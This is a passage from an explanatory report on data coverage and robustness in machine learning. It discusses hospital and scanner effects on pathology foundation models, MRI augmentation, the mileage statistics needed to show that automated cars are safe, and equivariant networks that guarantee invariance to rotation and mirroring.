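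Internal scores can also be too high because of how developers split their data. Pathology programs cut each slide into many small patches. Ebbert and Della Corte cite work by Bussola and colleagues in which having patches from the same patient in both the training and test sets inflated performance estimates by as much as 41%. Adding more patches from the same patients would not reveal this mistake.

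A model's average accuracy at a new hospital can also hide differences between groups of patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models for X-rays, skin photographs and eye images used demographic information, such as age and race, as shortcuts. Correcting for this could reduce the differences in error rates between groups on data like the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to new hospitals. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer there.

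*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a 2026 study of slides from several centres, cites an independent clinical comparison of very large pathology models. No model was best at everything, and performance still varied appreciably between sites.

### Ten models and the hospital's signature

Pathology is a good test of data collection because its foundation models have trained on very large numbers of slides. A foundation model is a large network trained once on varied data, usually without labels, and then reused for many tasks. In pathology, it turns each patch of tissue into a list of numbers called an embedding. A hospital can then train a small classifier on the embeddings, which takes far fewer labelled slides than training a whole network.

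*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tests whether the embeddings of pathology foundation models reflect the tissue or the laboratory that prepared it. It uses 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Twenty of the 25 combinations of cancer type and centre were available, and each contributed ten patches from each of ten slides.

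For every patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. The robustness index compares two totals over all patches:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

An index below 1 means that patches from the same centre are more alike than patches of the same cancer type. The index doesn't measure how much a model has learned about cancer. Even random embeddings would score about 1 on this dataset, because two randomly chosen patches have about a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre.

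Of the ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the centre from any of the ten models' embeddings with 93 to 99% accuracy. For Phikon-v2, it identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83%.

A classifier could in principle ignore the centre even if the embedding reveals it, so De Jong and colleagues examined whether the centre contributed to mistakes. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong cancer. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre, because the analysis used only the two cancers with data from all five centres. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from that centre. Logistic regression can give more weight to the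 useful parts of an embedding, but it also did worse on patches that the vote had misclassified because of their centre.

An eleventh, smaller model shows that hiding the centre is not enough. Its developers designed it to be more robust, and the centre could be identified from its embeddings only 69% of the time. But the cancer type could be identified only 49% of the time, compared with 83% for Phikon-v2.

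### Does more data make the models more robust?

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) extended this work in PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Their robustness index leaves out neighbours that share both the class and the centre, or neither. If SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from other centres, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre, then

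RI = SO / (SO + OS)

This index runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the 50 neighbours of a patch divide as follows:

| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 20 | 10 |
| Other class | 15 | 5 |

De Jong and colleagues' index, R, is 30/35, or about 0.86, while PathoROB's index, RI, is 10/25, or 0.40. For the same neighbours, R is above 1 exactly when RI is above 0.5, since both require SO to be larger than OS. RI is more sensitive because it leaves out the 20 neighbours that share everything, which bring R closer to 1.

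BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, reports that all 20 models tested had robustness deficits. Classifiers could identify the medical centre from the models' embeddings with 88 to 98% accuracy. One classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

Ebbert and Della Corte, citing an earlier version of the study, report scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. This supports collecting more data, since the amount of data could account for about half of the variation in robustness between models (0.692² ≈ 0.48). However, the correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 20 models. If they were a random sample, its 95% interval would be roughly 0.36 to 0.87.

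The correlation does not isolate the effect of data quantity, because models trained on more data often also have more varied data, more weights and newer training methods. BIFOLD reports that the best performers were larger models with more diverse training data, along with models that combine images and text reports. Some developers have released two versions of a model, which allows a closer comparison. The index used here comes from de Jong and colleagues.

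| Model | Training data | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 40 million patches | 0.84 |
| Phikon-v2 | 460 million patches | 0.74 |
| UNI | 100,000 slides | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | More than 350,000 slides | 0.93 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million slides | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million slides | 1.20 |

In two of the three pairs of models, the model with more data was more robust. In the third, Phikon-v2 was less robust than Phikon despite having more than ten times as much data. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology models and found diminishing returns from making them larger. In a 2026 study by Thiringer and colleagues, cited in the paper on contrastive fine-tuning, laboratories scanned the same slides on different devices, and neither model size nor the scale of training reliably predicted robustness.

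Ebbert and Della Corte ran a smaller test within a single institution, using nine slides from nine patients. Classifiers had to tell healthy prostate tissue from several grades of cancer. When the training and test patches came from the same slide, accuracy for the seven foundation models was between 71.5% and 79.6%. When the classifier was trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth, accuracy fell by 20 to 27 percentage points.

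Nine slides are too few to rank the models, and any classifier would probably struggle to learn from eight patients. But HistoEncoder, which had trained on 48 million patches of prostate tissue, had the best accuracy on unseen slides (59.7%), ahead of Virchow2 (47.2%), which had trained on 3.1 million slides of many tissues. HistoEncoder also encoded the identity of the slide more strongly than any other model. The relevance of training data may therefore matter more than its amount, and a model that encodes irrelevant details can still be the most accurate one available.

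### The same tissue on many scanners

A laboratory can capture more technical variation without finding more patients by scanning a single slide on several machines and staining neighbouring sections of the same tissue in several ways. The PLISM dataset does this for 46 types of human tissue, using 13 versions of the H&E stain and seven slide scanners. It includes all 91 combinations of stain and scanner, and software has aligned the images so that each location appears in all of them.

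A method called SPECTRA, from the 2026 paper on contrastive fine-tuning, uses these matched images to adjust existing foundation models. Its developers trained small additional sets of weights, fewer than 5% as many as in the original model. At each step, the program picks two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations in the tissue. For each patch in the first combination, the model should find the matching patch among the 900 in the second. Leaving aside some reweighting, the loss for patch i is

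loss_i = −log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

where s_ij is the similarity between patch i and candidate j, and τ is 0.07. The loss falls when the two images of the same location become more alike than images of different locations. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so recognising these cannot help to find the match. If the model could not distinguish the candidates at all, the loss would be ln 900, or about 6.8.

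SPECTRA's developers left two scanners and three stains out of training. They then tested whether the models could pick the matching patch in a different stain from 256 candidates, using combinations that included at least one excluded scanner or stain.

| Model | PathoROB index before | PathoROB index after | Correct stain matches before | Correct stain matches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 69.6% | 89.7% |
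| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 68.2% | 91.2% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 76.1% | 91.3% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 56.0% | 88.3% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 59.7% | 93.1% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 69.6% | 90.3% |

Matching across scanners improved to over 99% for every model, which is good evidence that covering some scanners and stains can prepare a model for others. With only the 50 slide images that remained for training and at most 200 training steps, Phikon-v2 came close to the original score of Virchow2, which had trained on 3.1 million slides.

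The PathoROB gains are probably somewhat too large, because SPECTRA's developers used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep. The matching test used the same tissue locations as training, so it shows little about unfamiliar tissue. A more independent test covered 38 classification tasks on slides from CPTAC, another cancer collection. Every model's average AUC rose on that test, by 0.009 to 0.038. None of these tests measured diagnostic accuracy in a hospital.

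On one set of TCGA classification tasks, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Average calibration, or how well a model's predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, got worse for four of the seven models. The SPECTRA paper gives two possible reasons for the TCGA losses. The models may have stopped using the site as a shortcut, which would be welcome, or they may have lost useful biological information. Sections with different stains are neighbouring slices that don't contain exactly the same cells, so training a model to treat them as alike may remove small biological differences.

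Other work suggests that modest adjustments can help. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) used their own method to adjust ten models, raising the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. They reported no loss in other performance. However, SPECTRA's developers point out that, as of September 2026, the paper did not describe the method or its training data, so others could not reproduce the work.

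In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used strong augmentation to train a small set of extra weights and found fewer signs of the source dataset in the resulting embeddings. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of rare tumours called sarcomas, found that foundation models became more robust when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

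These results support careful collection. A laboratory that owns the tissue can choose which stains and scanners to include, and the tissue's label stays correct for every new combination. But the laboratory cannot show how the same tissue would look at another stage of the disease or in a patient of a different age. With MRI, even technical variation is harder to cover, because the patient has to return for every scan.

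### When augmentation can replace scanners

Augmentation is well suited to scanner variation in MRI because researchers understand much of how the image is formed. Meyer and colleagues used this knowledge to vary the contrast of brain scans without collecting new ones. Their network outlines structures such as the hippocampus, and the correct outline doesn't change when the scanner makes one tissue brighter and another darker.

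Their program first fits three bell curves to the brightness values in a scan, roughly one each for fluid, grey matter and white matter. Each curve k has a mean μ_k and a standard deviation σ_k. The program then shifts these randomly to μ′_k and σ′_k, and gives a point with brightness v the new value

v′_k = μ′_k + σ′_k (v − μ_k)/σ_k

A point that was one standard deviation brighter than average for its tissue stays one standard deviation brighter. If grey matter has a mean brightness of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the program changes these to 0.56 and 0.04, a grey-matter point at 0.55 moves to 0.60. Near a boundary, where a point might belong to either of two tissues, the program averages the two new values, weighted by the probability of each tissue.

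Meyer and colleagues trained two networks on 179 scans of healthy people from a single scanner, and two on 251 scans of patients with multiple sclerosis from many scanners. One network in each pair used the augmentation. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two regions divided by their combined size, so 1 means a perfect match.

| Training data | Augmentation | Dice score on unseen scanners |
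|---|---|---|
| One scanner | No | 0.899 |
| One scanner | Yes | 0.914 |
| Many scanners | No | 0.919 |
| Many scanners | Yes | 0.928 |

Augmentation gave the single-scanner network three-quarters of the benefit of training on many scanners. It also helped the network that already had varied data. The comparison is imperfect because the patients with multiple sclerosis had brain lesions that were largely absent from the single-scanner data. Meyer and colleagues also chose the range of the random changes using the same multi-scanner collection that supplied the test scans, so they needed some varied data to know how much to vary the contrast.

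Ten patients had scans on more than one machine, which allows a direct test of whether measurements stay the same across machines. With training data from many scanners, augmentation halved the typical difference in measured hippocampus volume between machines, from 0.26 to 0.13 millilitres, but the typical difference for white matter grew from 49 to 57 millilitres. Better average overlap with the correct outline therefore did not mean that every structure was measured more consistently.

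The method can also fail if its assumptions about the image are wrong. MRI scans often have a bias field, a gradual change in brightness across the image. Meyer and colleagues normally removed it first, because otherwise white matter in a dark area can have the same brightness as grey matter in a bright one. When they left it in, augmentation lowered the overall Dice score from 0.910 to 0.895. The score for the lateral ventricles, two fluid-filled spaces in the brain, fell from 0.941 to 0.845, and at the tenth percentile, among the worst results, it fell from 0.854 to 0.554.

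SynthSeg, developed by Billot and colleagues, takes the idea further. Its training program discards the brightness of the original scan and starts from a map that labels the tissue at every point. It assigns each tissue a random brightness, deforms the anatomy, and adds random noise and a bias field. Many of the resulting scans are deliberately unlike anything a real machine would produce, because a network trained on arbitrary contrasts cannot rely on any particular one. Meyer and colleagues report that the approach works well on brain scans of any contrast, without prior correction. Dorfner and colleagues cite SynthSeg and related methods as evidence that extensive augmentation can improve performance across sites.

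SynthSeg has an advantage over most diagnostic models because it generates its training images from label maps, which already contain the correct answer. Whatever brightness the program gives the hippocampus, the map still shows where it is. SynthSeg's designers could therefore vary the scanner's effects on the image far beyond anything in their data without making any labels wrong.

No comparable method exists for generating the appearance of disease. To generate every form of an early tumour, a program would need rules for how that tumour can change the shape and texture of tissue, and which changes distinguish it from harmless ones. A developer can paint lesions into healthy scans, but has to guess their shapes and textures or take them from known cases. A generative model that learns from existing scans has the same limitation. Randomising brightness can also remove the evidence a doctor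 needs, because in some scans brightness is what distinguishes diseased tissue from healthy tissue. Meyer and colleagues' method cannot reliably separate multiple sclerosis lesions from grey matter, because the two can be equally bright.

If augmentation made a model completely invariant to vendor, protocol and artefacts, the 48,000 combinations counted earlier would be divided by 5 × 6 × 4 = 120, leaving 400. Thirty cases of each would be 12,000 scans, or 15 years of cases instead of 1,800. Most of the remaining combinations describe differences between patients, so covering them would still require scans from different patients. This estimate is optimistic because metal implants create artefacts that depend on the scanner and the protocol, and a program that changes only contrast does not reproduce them.

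## How far can accumulated mileage cover road driving?

A fleet of cars can keep recording street scenes, so driving data are not scarce in the way that data on a rare disease are. But nearly all of these scenes are uneventful, and a car also has to be safe in the few that are not. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous events is the main obstacle to safe automated driving. Most of the data contain almost no information about these events, so the amount needed for learning and testing grows as the events become rarer.

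### Why precision depends on failures

Suppose a car fails with probability p in each mile, and a tester counts k failures in n independent miles. The estimated failure rate k/n has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The relative precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the tester sees, which is np on average. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. That takes 10,000 miles if the car fails once in 100 miles, and 100 million if it fails once in a million miles. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't show this problem because it bounds the absolute error. For a million trials, its margin is 0.14 percentage points, which is 1,400 times a failure rate of one in a million.

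Rarity is a separate problem from the better-known "curse of dimensionality". Determining a function of d variables to within ε on a grid, knowing only that its steepness is limited, takes about (1/ε)^d points, so each added variable multiplies the number of points needed. Rare events are hard to sample even with a single variable, as with a coin that lands heads once in a million tosses. Driving has both problems because weather, roads and other people's behaviour combine, much as the conditions of a medical scan do.

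Rarity also affects training, because the program estimates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, from a batch of examples. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, compare this estimate with one that sets the contributions of all ordinary examples to zero. They assume that these contributions cancel out on average and are typically as large as those of dangerous examples. If dangerous examples make up a share ρ of the data, the variance of the usual estimate is then at least 1/ρ times that of the other estimate.

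For example, suppose each frame contributes an amount of size 1 to the average, and one frame in a million is dangerous. The useful signal in the average is one millionth, and the noise over n frames is about 1/√n, so it takes 10¹² frames for the signal to equal the noise. If the ordinary frames are set to zero, a million recorded frames are enough for the two to be equal.

Liu and Feng expect the assumption about size to hold roughly at the start of training, when the weights are random. Later, the network handles ordinary frames well and their contributions shrink, so the factor 1/ρ probably overstates the difficulty for a trained network. Even so, they say the imbalance in safety-critical driving data often exceeds a million to one, whereas existing rebalancing methods usually cope with less than a thousand to one.

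Dangerous frames, like any rare condition, have little effect on the average loss. If the average loss is 0.1 and one frame in a million is dangerous, each with a loss of 10, handling them all perfectly would lower the average by only 0.01%.

### From no failures to 275 million miles

If a fleet drives n miles without a failure, how high could its failure rate still be? With a failure probability of p in each independent mile, the chance of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester can reject, at 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains satisfies

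(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so −n·ln(1 − p) = ln 20 ≈ 3

For small p, −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

This is where the earlier figure of 299 images for an error rate of 1% came from.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to automated cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that automated cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

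3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for more demanding claims, and for injuries and crashes.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
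|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Researchers have concluded that test driving before cars go on sale cannot, by itself, show that they will cause few enough deaths. A developer can test claims about crashes and injuries much sooner.

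### When the miles are not alike

The rule of three treats every mile as a separate draw from the same distribution. This requires independent miles, fixed software and unchanged conditions, and real fleets don't fully meet any of them.

Miles driven by cars with the same software may not be independent, because the cars can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a fleet fails only in dense fog, which its city has one day a year on average. A very large fleet could drive 275 million miles there in 100 days and still have about a 76% chance of meeting no dense fog. For this kind of failure, the sample size is 100 days, however many cars are on the road. If the fleet meets no dense fog in those 100 days, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of days with dense fog.

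Developers update their software often, so a long driving record usually covers many versions. If twelve versions share 275 million miles equally, each has about 23 million. Judged only on its own mileage, each version could still cause up to 13 deaths per 100 million miles. Most updates change little, so the older miles are still useful evidence, but how useful depends on what the update changed, which cannot be determined from mileage.

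Accumulated mileage, like a benchmark, also covers some conditions less than others. If 1% of the miles were in snow, the bound for snow is a hundred times weaker than the overall one, and if no miles were in snow, there is no bound for it. Human performance varies too. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lists population density, urbanisation and climate among the factors that influence fatality rates. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the standard that automated cars have to meet changes over time.

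### What driverless fleets have shown

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table compares Waymo's crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault, with the company's estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

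| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, people | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than expected for human drivers, a reduction of 55 crashes. This implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. If crashes are independent, a count of 3 is compatible with an expected count of up to about 9, so luck cannot explain the difference.

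The estimate for human drivers involves some judgement. Waymo assumes that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and it adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. But in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of drivers of recent models.

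An independent study found a similar but smaller effect. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety describes its study of crashes from 2021 to 2024, which included only those that a person would probably have reported to the police, even minor ones. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The researchers had to judge which crashes people would report, but even if they had missed half of Waymo's, its rate would be 37% lower than the human rate.

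IIHS notes that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. The researchers counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but could not calculate a crash rate for either. The good results therefore support a claim about Waymo, not about automated cars in general.

These records resolve much of the concern Kalra and Paddock raised about injuries, but not the one about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, which is too few for a useful comparison, and Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatality rates. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit and killed him, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Even if this were the only death in Waymo's record, the 95% upper bound on its fatality rate would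 be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09.

The crash rate also describes the whole taxi service, including its sensors and the staff who advise the cars remotely in unusual situations. A vision network could perform badly in some conditions without causing crashes if other sensors compensate or the company keeps its cars off the road in those conditions. A developer who reuses the network in another car cannot assume the same crash rate.

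### Making dangerous events common

A tester can also raise the share of dangerous events. In importance sampling, a simulator draws situations x from a distribution q with many dangerous events, instead of from the real distribution p. It then weights each failure by how much commoner that situation is in reality:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σᵢ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose another driver makes a dangerous manoeuvre in one encounter in 10,000, and the automated car fails in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The failure rate is then one in a million encounters, so seeing 100 failures takes about 100 million encounters. If a simulator includes the manoeuvre in half of all encounters, about 20,000 encounters produce the same number of failures. Each simulated failure then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for how much more often the manoeuvre occurs in the simulator.

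This method works well when only one variable changes. Suppose the simulator also alters 20 features that have no effect on failure, making each appear in 50% of encounters instead of 10%. Each feature multiplies the average squared weight by 0.1²/0.5 + 0.9²/0.5 = 1.64, and 1.64²⁰ is about 20,000. The tester then needs roughly 400 million simulated encounters, more than they would need without the method. Liu and Feng say this growth in variance is why most such tests cover only short scenes with few other road users.

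Feng and colleagues developed dense deep reinforcement learning to get around this. As Liu and Feng describe it, a neural network controls the cars around the automated car and learns manoeuvres that test it. The method uses safety measures to identify the critical moments and trains only on those, in line with the theorem about setting ordinary examples to zero. Changing the other cars' behaviour only at those moments also means altering far fewer variables. Liu and Feng report that the method greatly reduces the variance of the gradient.

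Choosing the critical moments takes care. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone are not enough to train a car to drive safely, because the program must also learn from near misses that the car handled well. A drive that ends in a crash may also begin with minutes of uneventful driving, which should be left out.

In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a related approach to predict failures when safe examples outnumbered dangerous ones by more than 10,000 to one. They filtered out obviously safe examples, trained a classifier on the harder ones, and adjusted its last layers using only episodes that ended in a critical event. The method did better than traditional ones, but it was tested on a simulated lunar lander and a walking robot, not cars.

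All of these methods depend on the simulator reproducing how often other people do dangerous things, how they react to the automated car, and how the scene looks to the car's sensors. If the simulator makes the dangerous manoeuvre ten times too rare under p, the estimated failure rate is also ten times too low, and more simulated encounters only make the wrong number more precise. Correcting the frequency requires observing enough real manoeuvres, which brings back the original problem. A simulator also cannot reveal a failure caused by something it does not include, such as an unfamiliar kind of glare.

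Developers can select rare events from real driving instead of simulating them. In what Tesla calls shadow mode, a program compares what a human driver does with what the automated system would have done, and saves the cases where they differ. It would miss a hazard that both the driver and the system overlooked. Liu and Feng note that the literature gives no details of how shadow mode works.

A better model might need fewer dangerous examples. Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in under 100 hours, and they suggest that models which combine vision and language may be able to reason about situations missing from their training data. This could reduce the data needed for learning, but not the number of test miles, because the rule of three applies regardless of how much driving a car has trained on.

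### From one city to another

Waymo's own figures allow a rough test of whether a safety record in some cities carries over to others. Its cars had about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles combined. In Austin and Atlanta, where they have driven much less, the rates were 0.52 and 0.81. Both are within about 25% of the combined rate, although human drivers' rates differ more than threefold across the five areas.

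This is encouraging, but the Atlanta rate rests on only about seven crashes and is compatible with anything from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles. The areas are also similar. Waymo says none of them has appreciable snowfall, and it leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars operate around construction sites. According to *Data*, federal records showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so the crash record there would not have revealed the problem.

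Suppose Waymo entered a city with snow on 5% of its miles, and its injury crash rate in snow was 13.4 per million miles, 20 times its usual 0.67. Its average for the city would still be only about 1.3, well below the 3.77 for human drivers in the areas where it now operates. The 271.3 million miles can't rule out such a high rate in snow, because so few of them, if any, were driven in snow.

Miles driven in a new condition, such as snow, can support a claim about safety in that condition. To show that the injury crash rate in snow is below 3.77 per million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 800,000 snowy miles without an injury crash. People probably crash more often in snow too, so the right benchmark may be a higher rate. The miles should come from many snowfalls, because miles from a single storm would test little beyond that storm. To show that the death rate in snow is below the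 2013 human rate, the fleet would need to drive 275 million snowy miles without a death, which is more than Waymo has driven in all weather.

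## Which methods guarantee invariance, and at what cost?

Test miles and extra scans provide evidence only about the conditions in which they were collected. A proof of invariance shows that the model's answer stays the same when a condition changes, so it needs no images from the changed condition. Several methods aim for such a proof or a weaker guarantee. They differ in which images the guarantee covers and in what the developer has to know beforehand.

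### Averaging over every version of the image

The simplest method works with any model. Let r turn a square image by 90 degrees, and let f be any network that gives each class a score. Define a new model F that averages f over the four quarter-turns:

F(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)]

Now give F the turned image rx. The inputs to f become rx, r²x, r³x and r⁴x. Four quarter-turns bring the image back to where it started, so r⁴x = x and

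F(rx) = ¼ [f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x) + f(x)] = F(x)

The sum contains the same four terms in a different order. The argument doesn't depend on the weights, the training data or what the image shows, so the guarantee holds for every square image. The developer only needs to know that orientation shouldn't matter. The method requires running the network four times per image.

The proof requires the transformations to form a group. Averaging scores over rotations from −30 to 30 degrees does not guarantee invariance, because turning the image by 10 degrees shifts the range to −20 to 40. The two ranges overlap for 50 of their 60 degrees, so if scores lie between 0 and 1, the two averages can differ by up to one sixth.

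Averaging over all rotation angles would, in theory, guarantee invariance to any rotation. In a digital image, however, a turn of 10 degrees moves pixels to positions between the grid points, so the program has to interpolate and the guarantee is only approximate. Quarter-turns and mirror images only rearrange the pixels of a square image, so the guarantee for them is exact.

### Building the symmetry into each layer

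An equivariant network gets the same guarantee by sharing weights. An ordinary convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. A rotation-equivariant layer also applies each filter in four orientations, producing four response maps. When the image turns by 90 degrees, each map turns with it and moves to the next of the four orientations in the cycle. Later layers treat all four orientations alike, and the last one averages over positions and orientations, so these turns don't change the final output.

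Weight sharing can also save computation. For mirroring, a layer's features can be split into "even" ones, which stay the same when the image is mirrored, and "odd" ones, which change sign. An even input cannot contribute to an odd output, because mirroring would have to change the output's sign without changing the input. The same holds for odd inputs and even outputs. Half of the layer's weights are therefore zero, and the program can skip them. The ImageNet networks in *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) use this method and need about half the weights and half the arithmetic of the originals.

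*Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to all eight combinations of quarter-turns and mirroring. An equivariant linear layer in its vision transformers needs 12 multiplications for every 64 in an ordinary one, and an eighth as many weights. The largest networks matched the accuracy of ordinary ones on ImageNet with about 40% less computation. The saving is smaller than 12/64 suggests partly because these networks use equivariant layers only in their earlier part. The time saved depends on the hardware, but it gets closer to the saving in computation as networks get wider.

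Of the two kinds of network, only the invariant kind keeps the guarantee, because it discards orientation before it classifies the image. A hybrid network lets its later layers break the symmetry, so it can use the fact that trees usually grow upwards. It can also tell a 6 from a 9, which a fully invariant network cannot. A hospital that relies on invariance would have to check which kind it was buying.

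Built-in invariance is harder to get for other transformations. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), a thesis on locating objects in three dimensions with one camera, lists three drawbacks: someone has to model the transformation mathematically, a suitable equivariant design may not exist, and running one generally takes more computation. Hounie and colleagues note that networks built on rotated filters are feasible only for small sets of transformations or with coarse sampling.

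A design that is equivariant in theory may not be equivariant when it runs on a computer. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) finds that the main cause for continuous transformations is aliasing, where detail too fine for the pixel grid shows up as a false, coarser pattern, as when a striped shirt appears on television. The simple non-linear steps between layers contribute substantially, even in networks designed for equivariance.

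### Where augmentation catches up

Developers would have a second reason to build symmetry into networks if it also made them more accurate. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using simulated objects that fall and collide. The networks received each object's shape and position at two moments and predicted its position at a third. Shifting, turning or mirroring the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, leaves the laws of motion unchanged, so the symmetry is exact. The study compared a transformer with this symmetry built in to one without it.

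With unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the ordinary one at every amount of computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. In the fitted formula, the ordinary transformer's loss is proportional to C^(−0.268), where C is the amount of computation, so halving the loss takes about 13 times as much computation (2^(1/0.268)).

With little data, the equivariant network outperformed a network trained without augmentation by even more, but augmentation let the other network match it after thousands of passes through the same examples. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference.

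These results come from one physics problem, not from images. Brehmer and colleagues also measured computation by a theoretical count of operations, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. Their largest training run used a millionth of the computation used for the largest language models of 2024.

Later comparisons point in the same general direction, with exceptions:

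- In *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026), networks with augmentation seemed to approach the loss of equivariant ones as training went on, but closing the gap completely would have taken an extremely large number of passes through the data.
- In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025), a study of molecules, the error of equivariant networks fell faster as the dataset grew. With very little data, however, augmentation sometimes did better, the opposite of what people usually expect.
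- For images, *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites a 2020 study that found no advantage for equivariant networks in classification, and a 2022 study where they clearly beat augmented ones at outlining objects in spherical images. Larger networks and datasets helped in the 2022 study but did not close the gap.

A developer who only wants a low average loss can therefore often use augmentation and train for longer. But these comparisons all measure average performance, and an augmented network that reaches the same loss is still not guaranteed to be invariant. In Moskalev and colleagues' digit experiments, the two kinds of network differed by only 0.6 points in accuracy, but the learned invariance broke down as the images drifted from the training data.

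*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) combines data augmentation with a penalty on the distance between the network's weights and the set of exactly equivariant weights. If training reaches that set, the network has the same guarantee as one with built-in symmetry, and a developer can confirm it from the weights without testing any images. So far only a small numerical experiment supports the method.

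### Turning invariance into a constraint

Ordinary augmentation fixes in advance how many transformed copies the network sees. Hounie and colleagues instead fix how well the network must do on the copies. They minimise the loss on the original images under a condition:

minimise E[loss(f(x), y)] subject to E[loss(f(gx), y)] ≤ ε

where g favours the transformations that the network currently handles worst. To train a network this way, they attach a multiplier γ to the condition and minimise

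E[loss(f(x), y)] + γ · (E[loss(f(gx), y)] − ε)

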